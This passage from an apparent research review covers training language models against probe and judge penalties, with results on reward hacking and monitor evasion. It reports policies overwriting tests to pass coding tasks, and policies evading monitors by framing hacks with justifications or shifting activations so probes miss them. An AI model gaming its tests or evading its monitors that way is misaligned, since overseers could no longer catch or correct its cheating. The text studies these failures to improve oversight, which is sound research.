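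| | Harmfulness | Harmfulness after a forced opening | Safe requests answered | Other safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, attached penalty | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, frozen reader | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 67% |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 0.71 | 98% | 89% |
| Llama, attached penalty | 0.19 | 0.21 | 90% | 86% |
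| Llama, frozen reader | 0.01 | 0.02 | 86% | 81% |

The frozen reader almost eliminated harmful answers, but the models refused more safe requests. The researchers chose each method's least harmful checkpoint that answered at least 80% of the safe requests in the third column and kept at least 95% of the original model's usefulness. Mistral barely met the 80% threshold. It refused a third of the safe requests that weren't used to choose the checkpoint, up from 9% before training.

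The attached penalty could also reach very low harmfulness, but only when the models refused too much or lost usefulness. At the strength Libon and colleagues had used, it reduced harmfulness to 0.05–0.07, but the models answered only 36–52% of safe requests. No setting brought harmfulness below 0.15 while avoiding both problems.

Freezing the reader does not explain the difference in behaviour, because a detached penalty on Mistral's own activations, with a direction refitted after every update, also reached 0.01. The choice of direction mattered more. With the reader still frozen, replacing the difference of means with a probe raised harmfulness after a forced opening from 0.04 to about 0.3 on Mistral, and from 0.02 to between 0.32 and 0.44 on Llama. The researchers suggest that a reward should use the difference of means even if a probe detects the concept more accurately.

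Two methods that learn from a text judge did less well. Training on pairs of more and less harmful answers left harmfulness on Mistral at 0.25, and imitating the least harmful of several answers left it at 0.27. But neither method used the judge's score as a reward in the same RL algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show whether the signal or the training method made the difference.

All these figures come from single runs of at most 50 updates, and longer training made the answers worse. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, harmfulness with the frozen reader was still 0.01, but answers to harmful requests had grown to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases. Asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral replied that it was not a lawyer and strongly condemned illegal activities. The models now answered only 40% and 58%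 of the safe requests. Nothing in the reward favoured useful answers, and the KL penalty did not prevent the decline. In long runs, the attached penalty also degraded the text into nonsense.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the previously mentioned system for correcting false claims, which is the fullest use of probe scores as a reward. The system, called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), rewards the policy for repairing its own mistakes instead of penalising a bad behaviour.

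The policy, Gemma-3-12B-IT, writes long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to label claims in such answers as supported or false, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels. The policy can keep, retract or correct a flagged claim. Retractions and corrections have separate reward probes because a good correction must also supply a true replacement.

The probe score alone would not pay for readable or relevant text, so the researchers multiply three scores:

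*reward = legibility × relevance × probe score*

The original Gemma model judges the first two by reading the text. Because the scores multiply, a policy can't make up for an illegible answer by getting a higher probe score. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so another constraint keeps the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

The trained system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of that reduction needs the probes to keep running after training:

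| Source of the reduction | Percentage points | Needs the probes when answering? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 | No |
| Repairs in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 | Yes |
| Repairs fix or retract individual false claims | 13 | Yes |

The 58% reduction also depends on sampling 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim and choosing among them by probe score, although omitting this step lowered the result only slightly. When the system made the repairs but kept them out of the answer's context, the reduction was 31%. The original model achieved about the same reduction without any RL when the probes determined where it inserted repairs. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary, reports that such repairs made the rest of the untrained model's answers 24.9% less prone to false claims. A developer who trained with RLFR and then switched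 off the probes would keep only the 10% reduction.

Many errors remained even with the probes running. The monitoring probes caught 56% of the false claims in the trained policy's answers. The policy corrected 22% of the caught claims and properly retracted another 36%, so it dealt with about a third of all its false claims.

Cost is the strongest argument for probes. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search, compared with about $3,800 with the probes. They also tested a cheaper text judge by asking the original Gemma model to grade its own repairs from 1 to 10. When each method picked the best of 256 repairs, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations thus contained information about the quality of a repair that its written grades did not reflect. This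 is better evidence for reading activations than either cheating task provides, because no simple check of the text could judge the repairs as well.

The policy doesn't seem to have gamed the reward in the most obvious ways. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it didn't reduce its false claims by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

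These checks share a weakness because Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and judged the results. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes would learn to reward it and the evaluation would count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand to look for such errors.

Goodfire concludes from the experiment that a policy changes its behaviour far more easily than its representations. The design can't support that comparison, because the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model. Changes to the policy's own representations therefore couldn't raise its reward unless they also changed its text. Goodfire didn't report a run with the same probes on the policy's own activations, which would have tested the claim.

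## When does the policy learn to satisfy the penalty and hack anyway?

A penalty tends to fail when the probe or judge behind it misses a recognisable kind of hack and honest work gets too little reward to compete. Wong and colleagues penalised flagged hacks on a coding task, but most of their runs still ended in hacking. In an earlier study, the same group eliminated hacking with a probe penalty on almost the same task. The most likely reason is that the earlier probe was trained on examples of the hack itself, while the later one was trained on unrelated examples of deception.

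### What happened with simple penalties

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and switched off its written reasoning, so everything the model wrote was part of its answer. They used a coding task in which the policy could overwrite the tests, along with the medical chat and biography tasks mentioned earlier. In the medical chat, half the patients' leading questions suggested a wrong diagnosis, and agreeing with it earned half the reward of a correct answer. In the biography task, the reward weighted the number of facts twice as heavily as the share that were true.

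Each setting had ten runs with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. A coding run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if the trained policy solved fewer than half as many problems as it had before training.

The *monitor*, the model that flags hacks, was either a probe or a judge. The probe read the policy's own activations at layer 22 of 36, and its penalty was detached. It was trained on examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, but not of overwriting tests. The judge, Qwen3 235B, was given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. In the coding task, each flagged rollout lost 3 points, the whole reward for passing the tests.

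The model hacked in most runs with either monitor. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole.

### Evasion appeared first in the text, then in the activations

Wong and colleagues measured semantic evasion by running the policy's hacks through the original model and checking whether the probe caught them there. They measured representation evasion using representation drift, which is how much the probe's score changes when the same text is run through the trained model instead of the original.

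In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and the activations drifted only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. The average drift was −0.24 on the probe's 0-to-1 scale. The researchers say this result is contrary to an earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues, because it suggests an ordinary reward penalty is enough to cause representation evasion.

The order matters because the final model shows both kinds of evasion. Anyone who tested only that model might conclude that the altered activations made the hacking possible, even though the policy was already hacking successfully without them.

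A plausible reason for the order is that the monitor's output determines more of the update once hacking is common. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group hack successfully and the probe flags 12 of them. Every rollout gets a task reward of 3.5, so their advantages depend only on whether the probe flagged them. The four missed hacks get an advantage of 1.73 and the flagged ones get −0.58. This update does not reward solving the problem, but it does reward any side effect of training that lowers the probe's score on a hack.

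Wong and colleagues had also trained probes on other layers with the same examples. They found some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and slightly higher scores at layers 27 and 35. The penalty therefore seems to have mostly changed the part of the network that the probe was reading.

One run showed drift without any hacking. Its probe had a low threshold and falsely flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and the average drift was −0.2. The probe had become more accurate on the training rollouts, but it caught only 48% of a stored set of hacks, down from 89%. A developer who looked only at the policy's answers would have considered the run a complete success and missed this decline.

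Policies evaded the judge by changing how they presented their hacks. They added more explanations and apparent justifications around the code, although each such feature was only weakly correlated with the judge's errors. The evasion also worked on judges not used in training. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30 to 34%. Checking the finished model with a new judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

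More capable judges held up better during training, but their accuracy on stored rollouts before training did not predict this. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had almost the same accuracy, 85.7% and 85.2%. Yet policies trained against GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

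### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that the policy could not learn to evade. They did this by randomly flipping a fixed share of the rollouts' ground-truth labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, and the trained models solved at least as many problems.

Part of the explanation is the average reward for hacking. A successful hack gets 3.5, minus 3 if the monitor flags it. An honest attempt gets 0.5 if the program compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests, minus 3 if the monitor wrongly flags it. Wong and colleagues calculated this for the 90% monitor, with a policy that honestly solves 35% of the problems. The table extends the calculation to the other monitors, using the rates that the real ones achieved on stored rollouts.

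| Monitor | Hacks caught | False alarms | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

The probe's penalty was too weak even before the policy adapted to it, because a hack still earned more reward than an honest attempt. The judge's penalty was only just large enough to make the two rewards equal. So evasion is not the only reason these penalties failed.

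Average reward can't fully explain this either. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy leaves hacking as rewarding on average as the probe does, but it did at least as well in training. Its errors followed no pattern, so the policy couldn't learn to predict them.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how much this difference can matter. This example is an illustration and doesn't model the experiments. It uses the earlier case, in which β is 0.1, the reference model hacks 1% of the time, and a hack earns 1 more than honest work. It adds a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, never flags honest work, and subtracts 1 from the reward for each hack it catches.

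If the monitor misses hacks at random, every hack has the same 90% chance of losing its extra reward, so a hack earns on average only 0.1 more than honest work. Under the formula, the odds of hacking rise by a factor of exp(0.1/0.1), about 2.7, and the optimal policy hacks about 2.7% of the time.

Suppose instead that the monitor always misses one recognisable tenth of the hacks and always catches the rest. The missed hacks make up only 0.1% of the reference model's responses, but each keeps its full extra reward, so the optimal policy hacks about 96% of the time.

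| Hacks caught | Optimal hack rate if misses are random | Optimal hack rate if the monitor always misses the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 99% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 96% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 69% |

In this example, a monitor that catches 90% of hacks and misses the rest at random leaves far less hacking than one that catches 99% but always misses the same kind of hack.

Developers can't simply make a monitor's errors random, though. A real monitor normally gives the same text the same verdict, so a policy that finds a hack the monitor misses can repeat it. Combining several monitors would help if they missed different hacks, but the judges' shared loss of accuracy suggests that their weaknesses overlap.

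### How strong should the penalty be?

With a weak penalty, hacking still increases the total reward, while a very strong one can make the monitor's output matter more than the task. Wong and colleagues measured this balance as the monitor's share of the reward, which is the size of the penalty relative to the other rewards, averaged over the first 20 steps. They varied this share by changing the penalty's weight, the threshold for a flag, and how the penalty depended on the monitor's score.

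Hacking was less common where the monitor's share was larger (r = −0.65). With probes, a larger share also went with more negative drift, but the correlation was weaker (r = −0.24) and accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The evidence that a strong penalty suppresses hacking is therefore much better than the evidence that it causes evasion. When penalties were light or rare, the policies learned to hack without needing to evade them first, and incurred the occasional penalty.

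The heaviest setting caused a different failure. In 40% of these runs, the policy degenerated and stopped attempting the problems. This setting used a *progressive* penalty, which rises with the monitor's score instead of applying only above a threshold, and gave it twice the weight of the correctness reward.

When no solution in a group is correct, the penalty can favor a trivial program over an honest attempt. With a weight of 6, an honest failure that the probe scores at 0.3 earns 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, while a trivial program that compiles and scores 0.03 earns 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. The update therefore reinforces the trivial program, although it makes no attempt at the task. Policies that degenerated against probes had an average drift of −0.62, a far larger drift than in ordinary hacking runs. Such collapses occurred in 12 of the paper's 670 training runs.

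With probes, screening out flagged rollouts instead of penalising them eliminated representation drift, but some policies still learned to hack through semantic evasion. With judges, screening brought no benefit. Under a penalty, flagged hacks earn less reward than similar hacks that the probe missed, so the update can push the policy from the flagged hacks towards the missed ones. Screening may prevent drift by removing the flagged hacks' influence on the update, but the hacks that the probe misses are still rewarded.

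Even when Wong and colleagues screened with the true labels, hacking broke out in four of ten runs. The labels counted a rollout as a hack only if the policy overwrote the tests, passed its own version and had no correct solution. Rollouts in which the policy overwrote the tests therefore stayed in the update if it failed its own version or also solved the problem. The policy could keep overwriting tests, and no penalty discouraged it. Screening had a similar weakness in Fel and colleagues' Countdown runs.

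### What easier problems and better designs achieved

Easier problems reduce hacking because honest attempts get more reward. In the calculation above, a monitor with random errors makes honest attempts more rewarding than hacking only if its accuracy exceeds 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the policy can solve. The monitor has to be right more than 90% of the time if the policy can solve 20% of the problems, but only about 76% of the time if the policy can solve 49%.

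Wong and colleagues tested sets of coding problems at those two levels of difficulty and one in between. Without a monitor, all ten runs hacked on the hardest set and six of ten on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Extending those runs from 400 to 800 steps changed almost nothing, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. Easier problems also reduced hacking in runs with a monitor.

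They then redesigned the penalties for the medical and biography tasks. They replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, and switched to a more capable judge. When using probes, they replaced the penalty with screening. The table shows how far the hacking rate fell compared with training without a monitor.

| | Simple probe penalty | Redesigned use of the probe | Simple judge penalty | Redesigned judge penalty |
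|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | No reduction | 22.4 points | Some reduction | 23.2 points |
| Biographies | No reduction | 9 points | No reduction | 86.2 points |

In the medical chat, both redesigned methods reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe worked even though it was a poor detector. At its new threshold, it caught 75% of hacks on stored rollouts but also flagged 48% of the other answers. Under screening, a false alarm only wastes a rollout, and the policy's medical performance fell by 1.2 points.

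The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in the stored test set but only about 30% of those that emerged in training, because the policy's hacks differed from the stored examples. Screening and easier problems also slightly reduced the probe's performance.

The redesigned judge eliminated the biography hack but did not restore all the benefits of honest training. The share of true facts was 32%, compared with 11% in runs without a monitor and 49% in a model trained with the original reward.

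These improvements also depended on knowing the hack, because Wong and colleagues chose the new thresholds using labelled rollouts from each task. A developer facing an unknown loophole would not have such rollouts.

### An earlier success on the coding task

The group's earlier study, *Steering RL Training*, used the same model and loophole, with three 200-step runs per method. It trained its probe on hacks and other responses to held-out problems of the same kind. The penalty was again detached and equal to the reward for a correct solution.

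None of the three runs with the probe penalty ended in hacking, and each contained at most three successful hacks among roughly 51,000 rollouts. One of the three runs with a simulated 90%-accurate monitor did end in hacking, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. This seems to contradict the later finding about random errors.

The study suggests that the probe may have detected early signs of a hack. The accuracy figures may also be misleading, because the probe runs contained almost no hacks, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms on other rollouts. An accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't show that the probe would have missed 20% of hacks. It could have caught almost all of them, whereas the simulated monitor was designed to miss one in ten.

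Screening with the same probe was less effective, and one of three runs hacked. The two studies suggest that a penalty suppresses hacking better than screening does, but screening changes the activations less.

The earlier study also contained signs of evasion. In runs where the policy hacked, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. There were too few such runs to establish that evasion caused the drop.

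### Two student projects

In two small student projects from a Stanford course, training changed an internal score without improving the behaviour. These projects had few runs, so they are weaker evidence than the studies above.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a version of Countdown. A probe on the model's activations distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.98. They then used the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 steps, the average probe score rose to 0.99, while the average score from an exact checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32.

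In a run from an earlier checkpoint, the policy adopted a style of reasoning that had often accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. Every rollout came to use this style, whether or not the arithmetic was right. The probe had partly learned to recognise the style, but its high accuracy before the run didn't reveal this because style and correctness had occurred together.

Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided the collapse in two ways. In one, they multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, so a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. In the other, they used the probe only to choose which four of eight rollouts entered the update. Both methods gave slightly higher accuracy than the checker alone, but the differences were not significant on their stricter test. Both also need an exact checker, so they don't help when a probe is the only signal available.

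In the other project, on sycophancy, a student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions in which the user first stated a wrong answer. The reward subtracted both a judge's rating of how much the model deferred to the user and an internal score along a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy. The internal score fell by more than one standard deviation, but the judge's rating fell by only 1.7 points out of 100, which could be chance. The internal score dominated the reward because it could vary much more than the judge's rating.

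About 73% of the fall in the internal score remained when the original model processed the new text. The other 27% appeared only in the trained model's activations. That part could not have earned reward, because the penalty during training came from a frozen copy of the original model. It must have been a side effect of other changes, so drift away from a penalised direction isn't always evasion selected by the reward.

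### Why the results differ

The two coding studies from the same group are the closest comparison, because they used nearly the same model, loophole and penalty. Wong and colleagues also tested an *in-domain* probe, trained on the hacks from three of their own unmonitored runs. They then used the probe as a penalty in repeats of those three runs and in seven runs with new seeds.

| | Earlier study | Later study, simple probe | Later study, in-domain probe |
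|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples for the probe | Hacks on the same task | Unrelated deception | Hacks from three runs on the same task |
| Runs | 3 | 10 | 3 repeated and 7 new |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Hacking | None | Most runs | None in the repeated runs; suppressed in the new ones |
| Average drift | Not measured | −0.24 | 0.0 in the repeated runs; −0.32 in the new ones |

Most of the difference comes from how well the probe fits the hack. In both studies, probes trained on the actual hack suppressed it. On stored rollouts, the in-domain probe caught 92% of hacks, compared with 51% for the simple probe. However, according to an appendix, the in-domain runs used the medium-difficulty problems, so easier problems may account for part of their success.

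A probe that generalises well may not need examples of the exact hack. Wu and Tang's successful direction came from everyday sentences, but it detected coding hacks with an AUC of 97%. The simple probe in the later study reached only 84% on its task. Accuracy on the hacks that emerge therefore seems to matter more than where the training examples came from.

A close fit did not prevent drift, however. In the runs with new seeds, the in-domain probe suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by −0.32, at least as much as the simple probe's. Drift was absent only when the researchers repeated the runs that had supplied the probe's examples. They conclude that a probe must match the behaviour extremely closely to prevent evasion, though that result comes from three runs. Few developers could also afford to train a model once just to build a probe for training it again.

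On other tasks, the policy could earn reward honestly, which helps explain the successes there. In Fel and colleagues' Countdown game, it could almost always win by permitted means. A model can also usually refuse a harmful request or retract a doubtful claim. In the coding task, however, the policy could solve only about a fifth of the problems at first, and the experiment with easier problems shows directly that the availability of honest reward matters. But the earlier coding study used similarly hard problems and still succeeded, so honest reward can't explain the difference between the two studies.

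The penalty's weight can't explain it either. In both coding studies, a caught hack lost exactly the reward it had gained, so it scored the same as an honest failure. Weight may explain some of Wu and Tang's success, because their multiplicative penalty often made a caught hack score lower than an honest failure.

The earlier runs were half as long, so hacking could have started after they ended. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since both kinds of evasion appeared within the first 200 steps of the later study. The small number of runs is a greater concern. If half of all runs with a given penalty ended in hacking, three runs in a row without hacking would still happen one time in eight.

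Studies that measure different things can seem to disagree. The earlier study tracked the monitor's accuracy but not representation drift, so its clean runs may have had the same undetected drift as the later ones. Experiments with frozen readers don't test whether representation evasion increases the policy's reward.

The screened runs of Wong and colleagues come closest to a comparison without a probe penalty. In some of them the policy also hacked, but its activations did not drift, which suggests that the penalty caused the drift, rather than hacking alone.

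Semantic evasion can also make drift look small. If a hack already scores 0.1 on the original model's activations, training can lower that score by at most 0.1, however much the activations change. A drift near zero could therefore mean that the probe still works, or that the policy writes hacks the probe could never detect. To tell these cases apart, we need the probe's score on the original model's activations as well as the drift.

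## Can the penalised concept still be read after training?

The penalised concept can usually still be read after training, though not always by the probe that supplied the penalty. When training passed gradients through a probe, that probe often became much less accurate, but researchers could fit a new one that worked. When the penalty was detached or came from a frozen reader, the original probe lost less accuracy in most experiments. A developer can't infer any of this from the model's behaviour, because a model can stop cheating while the probe that detects cheating becomes inaccurate.

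### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring. Each level lets the developer change more of the original probe.

| Level | How the developer looks for the concept | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The existing monitor still works |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | The layer still holds the concept in a linear form, perhaps in a new direction |
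| 3 | A nonlinear classifier on the same layer | The layer still holds the concept in some form |
| 4 | A probe on another layer | The model still represents the concept somewhere |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The concept is visible in the text, whatever the trained model's activations contain |

If level 1 fails and level 2 succeeds, the model still represents the concept, but the developer has lost a detector and needs labelled examples to build a new one.

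### Two measures of a probe

Fel and colleagues measure the Countdown probe by its balanced accuracy and the harmfulness probe by its AUROC. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of bad examples the probe flags and the share of good examples it passes. *AUROC* is another name for AUC. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

Suppose a probe scores two harmful answers at 0.9 and 0.6, and two safe answers at 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful answer scores higher in three of the four harmful-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags both harmful answers and one of the safe ones, so its balanced accuracy is also 0.75.

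If training lowers all four scores by 0.5, their order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.75. But the probe no longer flags anything, and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. Choosing a new threshold would fix this probe, whereas a fall in AUROC means the order of the scores has got worse.

### Countdown

To test the probes, Fel and colleagues took rollouts that the base model had written before training and ran the same text through each policy at every tenth update. This shows how training changed the activations, but not whether the probe would catch new kinds of cheating.

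With an attached penalty, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. With a detached penalty or a frozen reader, it ended between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, including those from the attached runs. All of these penalties almost eliminated the cheating, so the original probe's failure under the attached penalty could not be detected from the policies' behaviour.

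The smaller fall in accuracy also occurred with the frozen reader, where a change in the policy's activations could not have lowered the penalty on a given text. Some loss of accuracy is therefore a side effect of training rather than evidence of evasion. Part of the larger fall could come from a threshold that no longer suited the scores, but the concept's direction also moved further in the attached runs. The refitted probe there was about 58 degrees from the original, compared with 41 to 49 degrees in the other runs.

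On Wong and colleagues' coding task, a detached penalty led to representation drift after hacking had become dominant. In Countdown, the cheating disappeared within about ten updates, so the policy had few cheats left to hide, which may explain why the detached penalty did less damage there.

### Harmful answers

For the models trained to avoid harmful answers, Fel and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and safe responses. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.87. After 50 updates with an attached penalty, its AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the probe used in training stayed fixed or was refitted after every update. A new linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. When the researchers used the same probe as a detached reward, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

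These runs also differed in how they turned the probe's score into a training signal. The control experiment described earlier isolates the effect of the gradient by adding an attached penalty to a loss computed on a frozen copy. Adding it lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15, to 0.67, on Mistral and by 0.10, to 0.74, on Llama. Each setting had only one run, but AUROC fell on both models.

The damage grew with longer training. After 400 attached updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually scored safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.70, still below the 0.83 to 0.87 that refitted probes reached across the layers. The original probes had lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, although the penalty acted on layer 19, so switching layers without refitting would not have helped much.

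The attached penalty also made the activations longer. A linear probe's score keeps falling as an activation grows in the direction the probe scores as safe, so training can lower the penalty without making the answer safer. The training code ignored any token whose activation was more than twice the base model's median length. The penalty therefore no longer corrected those tokens, and the measured loss could be low simply because many tokens were excluded. With the frozen reader, the typical length on Llama stayed within 3% of the base model's.

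Libon and colleagues, who introduced this attached method in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), also found that harmfulness stayed readable. When they updated the probe during training, its direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees. A newly fitted probe still responded to harmful content, giving its highest scores to the word "bomb" in an answer that was harmless on average. This is monitoring at level 2 and is compatible with the failure Fel and colleagues found at level 1.

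The original probe can still work after a rotation. Suppose a probe reads only the first entry of an activation, and harmful answers differ from safe ones by (2, 0) on average. If training changes that difference to (2, 2.4), the direction has rotated by about 50 degrees, but the gap in the first entry is still 2. The probe works as well as before if the spread within each group hasn't changed. Something similar happened on Mistral with the frozen reader. The difference of means rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

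### Three ways a probe can lose a concept

Fel and colleagues studied how probes fail in image classifiers, where they could control the unwanted concept. In their version of the Waterbirds dataset, every training image shows either a waterbird on a water background or a landbird on land, so a classifier can label them all correctly using only the background. They trained the whole network, an image model called DINOv2, with a penalty for relying on the background. The training was supervised, and gradients flowed through the penalty.

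The penalty acted on one fixed direction, and in some runs training moved the information about the background to another direction, where the penalty had no effect. A new linear probe can still find the concept there. Recomputing the penalised direction during training can keep the penalty on the concept as it moves. When the researchers did this every 50 steps, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%.

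In other runs, the network erased the background from the layer. One penalty multiplied how strongly the output depended on the background direction by how far the activation pointed along that direction. Training could bring the product to zero by reducing either quantity. It reduced the activation term, and even a refitted nonlinear probe could not read the background. When the researchers blocked the gradient through that term, the background stayed readable, much as detaching a probe penalty tends to preserve the probe.

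Erasure is hard to prove, because another kind of classifier might still find the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this on one text dataset after removing a concept from the activations. A small neural network identified the concept 52.9% of the time, but a classifier that compared each example with its nearest neighbours did so 57.3% of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would have been right 50.1% of the time.

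The third possibility is a *nonlinear encoding*, in which the concept changes how the entries of an activation vary together but leaves their averages the same. Suppose a wanted feature c and an unwanted feature u are each +1 or −1, and a layer stores the pair (c, c × u).

| | Activation when c = +1 | Activation when c = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = +1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| u = −1 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

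The difference of means is zero, and no linear probe can separate the two rows. But multiplying the two entries of any activation gives u exactly. The rows differ in their covariance, because the entries have the same sign when u is +1 and opposite signs when it is −1.

Fel and colleagues found this pattern when they applied LEACE to the ninth layer of the bird classifier. LEACE edits activations so that their average no longer depends on a concept. The original linear probe's AUROC for the background fell to 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59. Nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, both linear probes worked again, because the network had converted the nonlinear encoding back into a linear one.

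### Why a concept comes back in a new direction

Fel and colleagues explain re-encoding with a small linear network. An encoder W turns the input x into an activation Wx. A fixed *projection* P then deletes the direction that holds an unwanted feature, and an output layer w computes the prediction from what is left. They treat the projection as the limit of a very strong penalty. Write δ for the error, which is the prediction minus the correct answer if the loss is half the squared error. Their Proposition 1 gives the direction in which gradient descent moves the weights:

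*change in w = −PW × average of (δx)*

*change in W = −(Pw) × average of (δx)ᵀ*

Every change training makes lies in the space the projection keeps, so training can't alter the old encoding in the deleted direction. But it can encode the feature along Pw, the direction the output layer still uses.

For example, suppose the correct answer is c + u, where c is the wanted feature and u is the unwanted one. The two features are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At first, the encoder stores c in the first entry and u in the second, and the output layer adds the two entries. The projection then deletes the second entry.

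The prediction drops to c, so the error is −u. The average of δ × c is 0 and the average of δ × u is −1. Since w is (1, 1), Pw is (1, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the update therefore adds 0.1 × u to the first entry:

| | First entry | Second entry, deleted by the projection | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the projection | c | u | c + u |
| Just after it | c | u | c |
| After one step | c + 0.1u | u | c + 0.1u |
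| After two steps | c + 0.19u | u | about 1.01c + 0.19u |

The network starts using u again at the first step, at a speed that depends on how much the error correlates with u. If u had been useless for the task, the average of δ × u would have been zero and training would not have pushed the encoder to restore it. A hack that still earns task reward is useful in this sense, although the proposition covers a supervised network, not RL.

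The feature has also come back in the entry that holds c, so if the developer now deletes that direction too, c is also lost. Fel and colleagues saw this in a small nonlinear network when they recomputed the projection every 20 steps or more. Just after a new projection, accuracy was about 50%, although a network that used only the wanted features could have reached 65.2%.

Recomputing the projection every 10 steps or fewer led the network to learn a nonlinear encoding similar to c × u. Linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe recovered the feature almost perfectly. Accuracy stayed at 80% after a new projection, close to the best possible 80.6%. In another version of the experiment, recomputing every 20 steps was enough to have this effect, so the threshold depends on the network.

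The nonlinear encoding was useful only if later layers could decode it. In a control with no nonlinear layer above the projection, a nonlinear probe could still read the feature, but the model's accuracy fell to chance. A probe can find information that the rest of the model cannot use.

### Which of these happened in language models

In the RL runs on Countdown, Fel and colleagues found that the penalised concept had been re-encoded in a new direction, without disappearing or becoming mainly nonlinear. The refitted linear probe was so accurate that a nonlinear one could have added little. For harmful answers, a nonlinear probe raised the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the gain was similar in a model trained without a harm penalty.

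Some of the attached runs on harmful answers refitted the probe after every update, a schedule that would produce a nonlinear encoding in the small network. A penalty usually leaves some of the concept in place, whereas a projection removes a direction completely, so the penalty may have put less pressure on the model to find another encoding. The nonlinear encoding also developed more slowly than the linear one in the small network. The language-model results don't rule out a nonlinear encoding in longer or larger training runs.

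Re-encoding also appeared when Fel and colleagues trained a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and penalised its reliance on a direction for sycophancy. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted linear probe separated the test examples perfectly. This was again a single run.

### Training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of using probes to train Gemma-3-1B. They trained each probe on 500 of the model's replies to toxic comments, with labels from a text classifier.

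In the first method, the base model wrote five replies to each comment. The researchers used a probe to score the replies, taking the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model to favour the preferred replies. The probe affected training only through this choice of text, so no gradient passed through its score. For comparison, the researchers also used the text classifier to choose the pairs.

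The second method trains the model to imitate toxic comments, with an attached probe penalty to limit the harm. The table shows how often the trained models gave toxic replies, followed by the AUROC of three kinds of probe. Held-out probes were fitted before training but not used in it.

| | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
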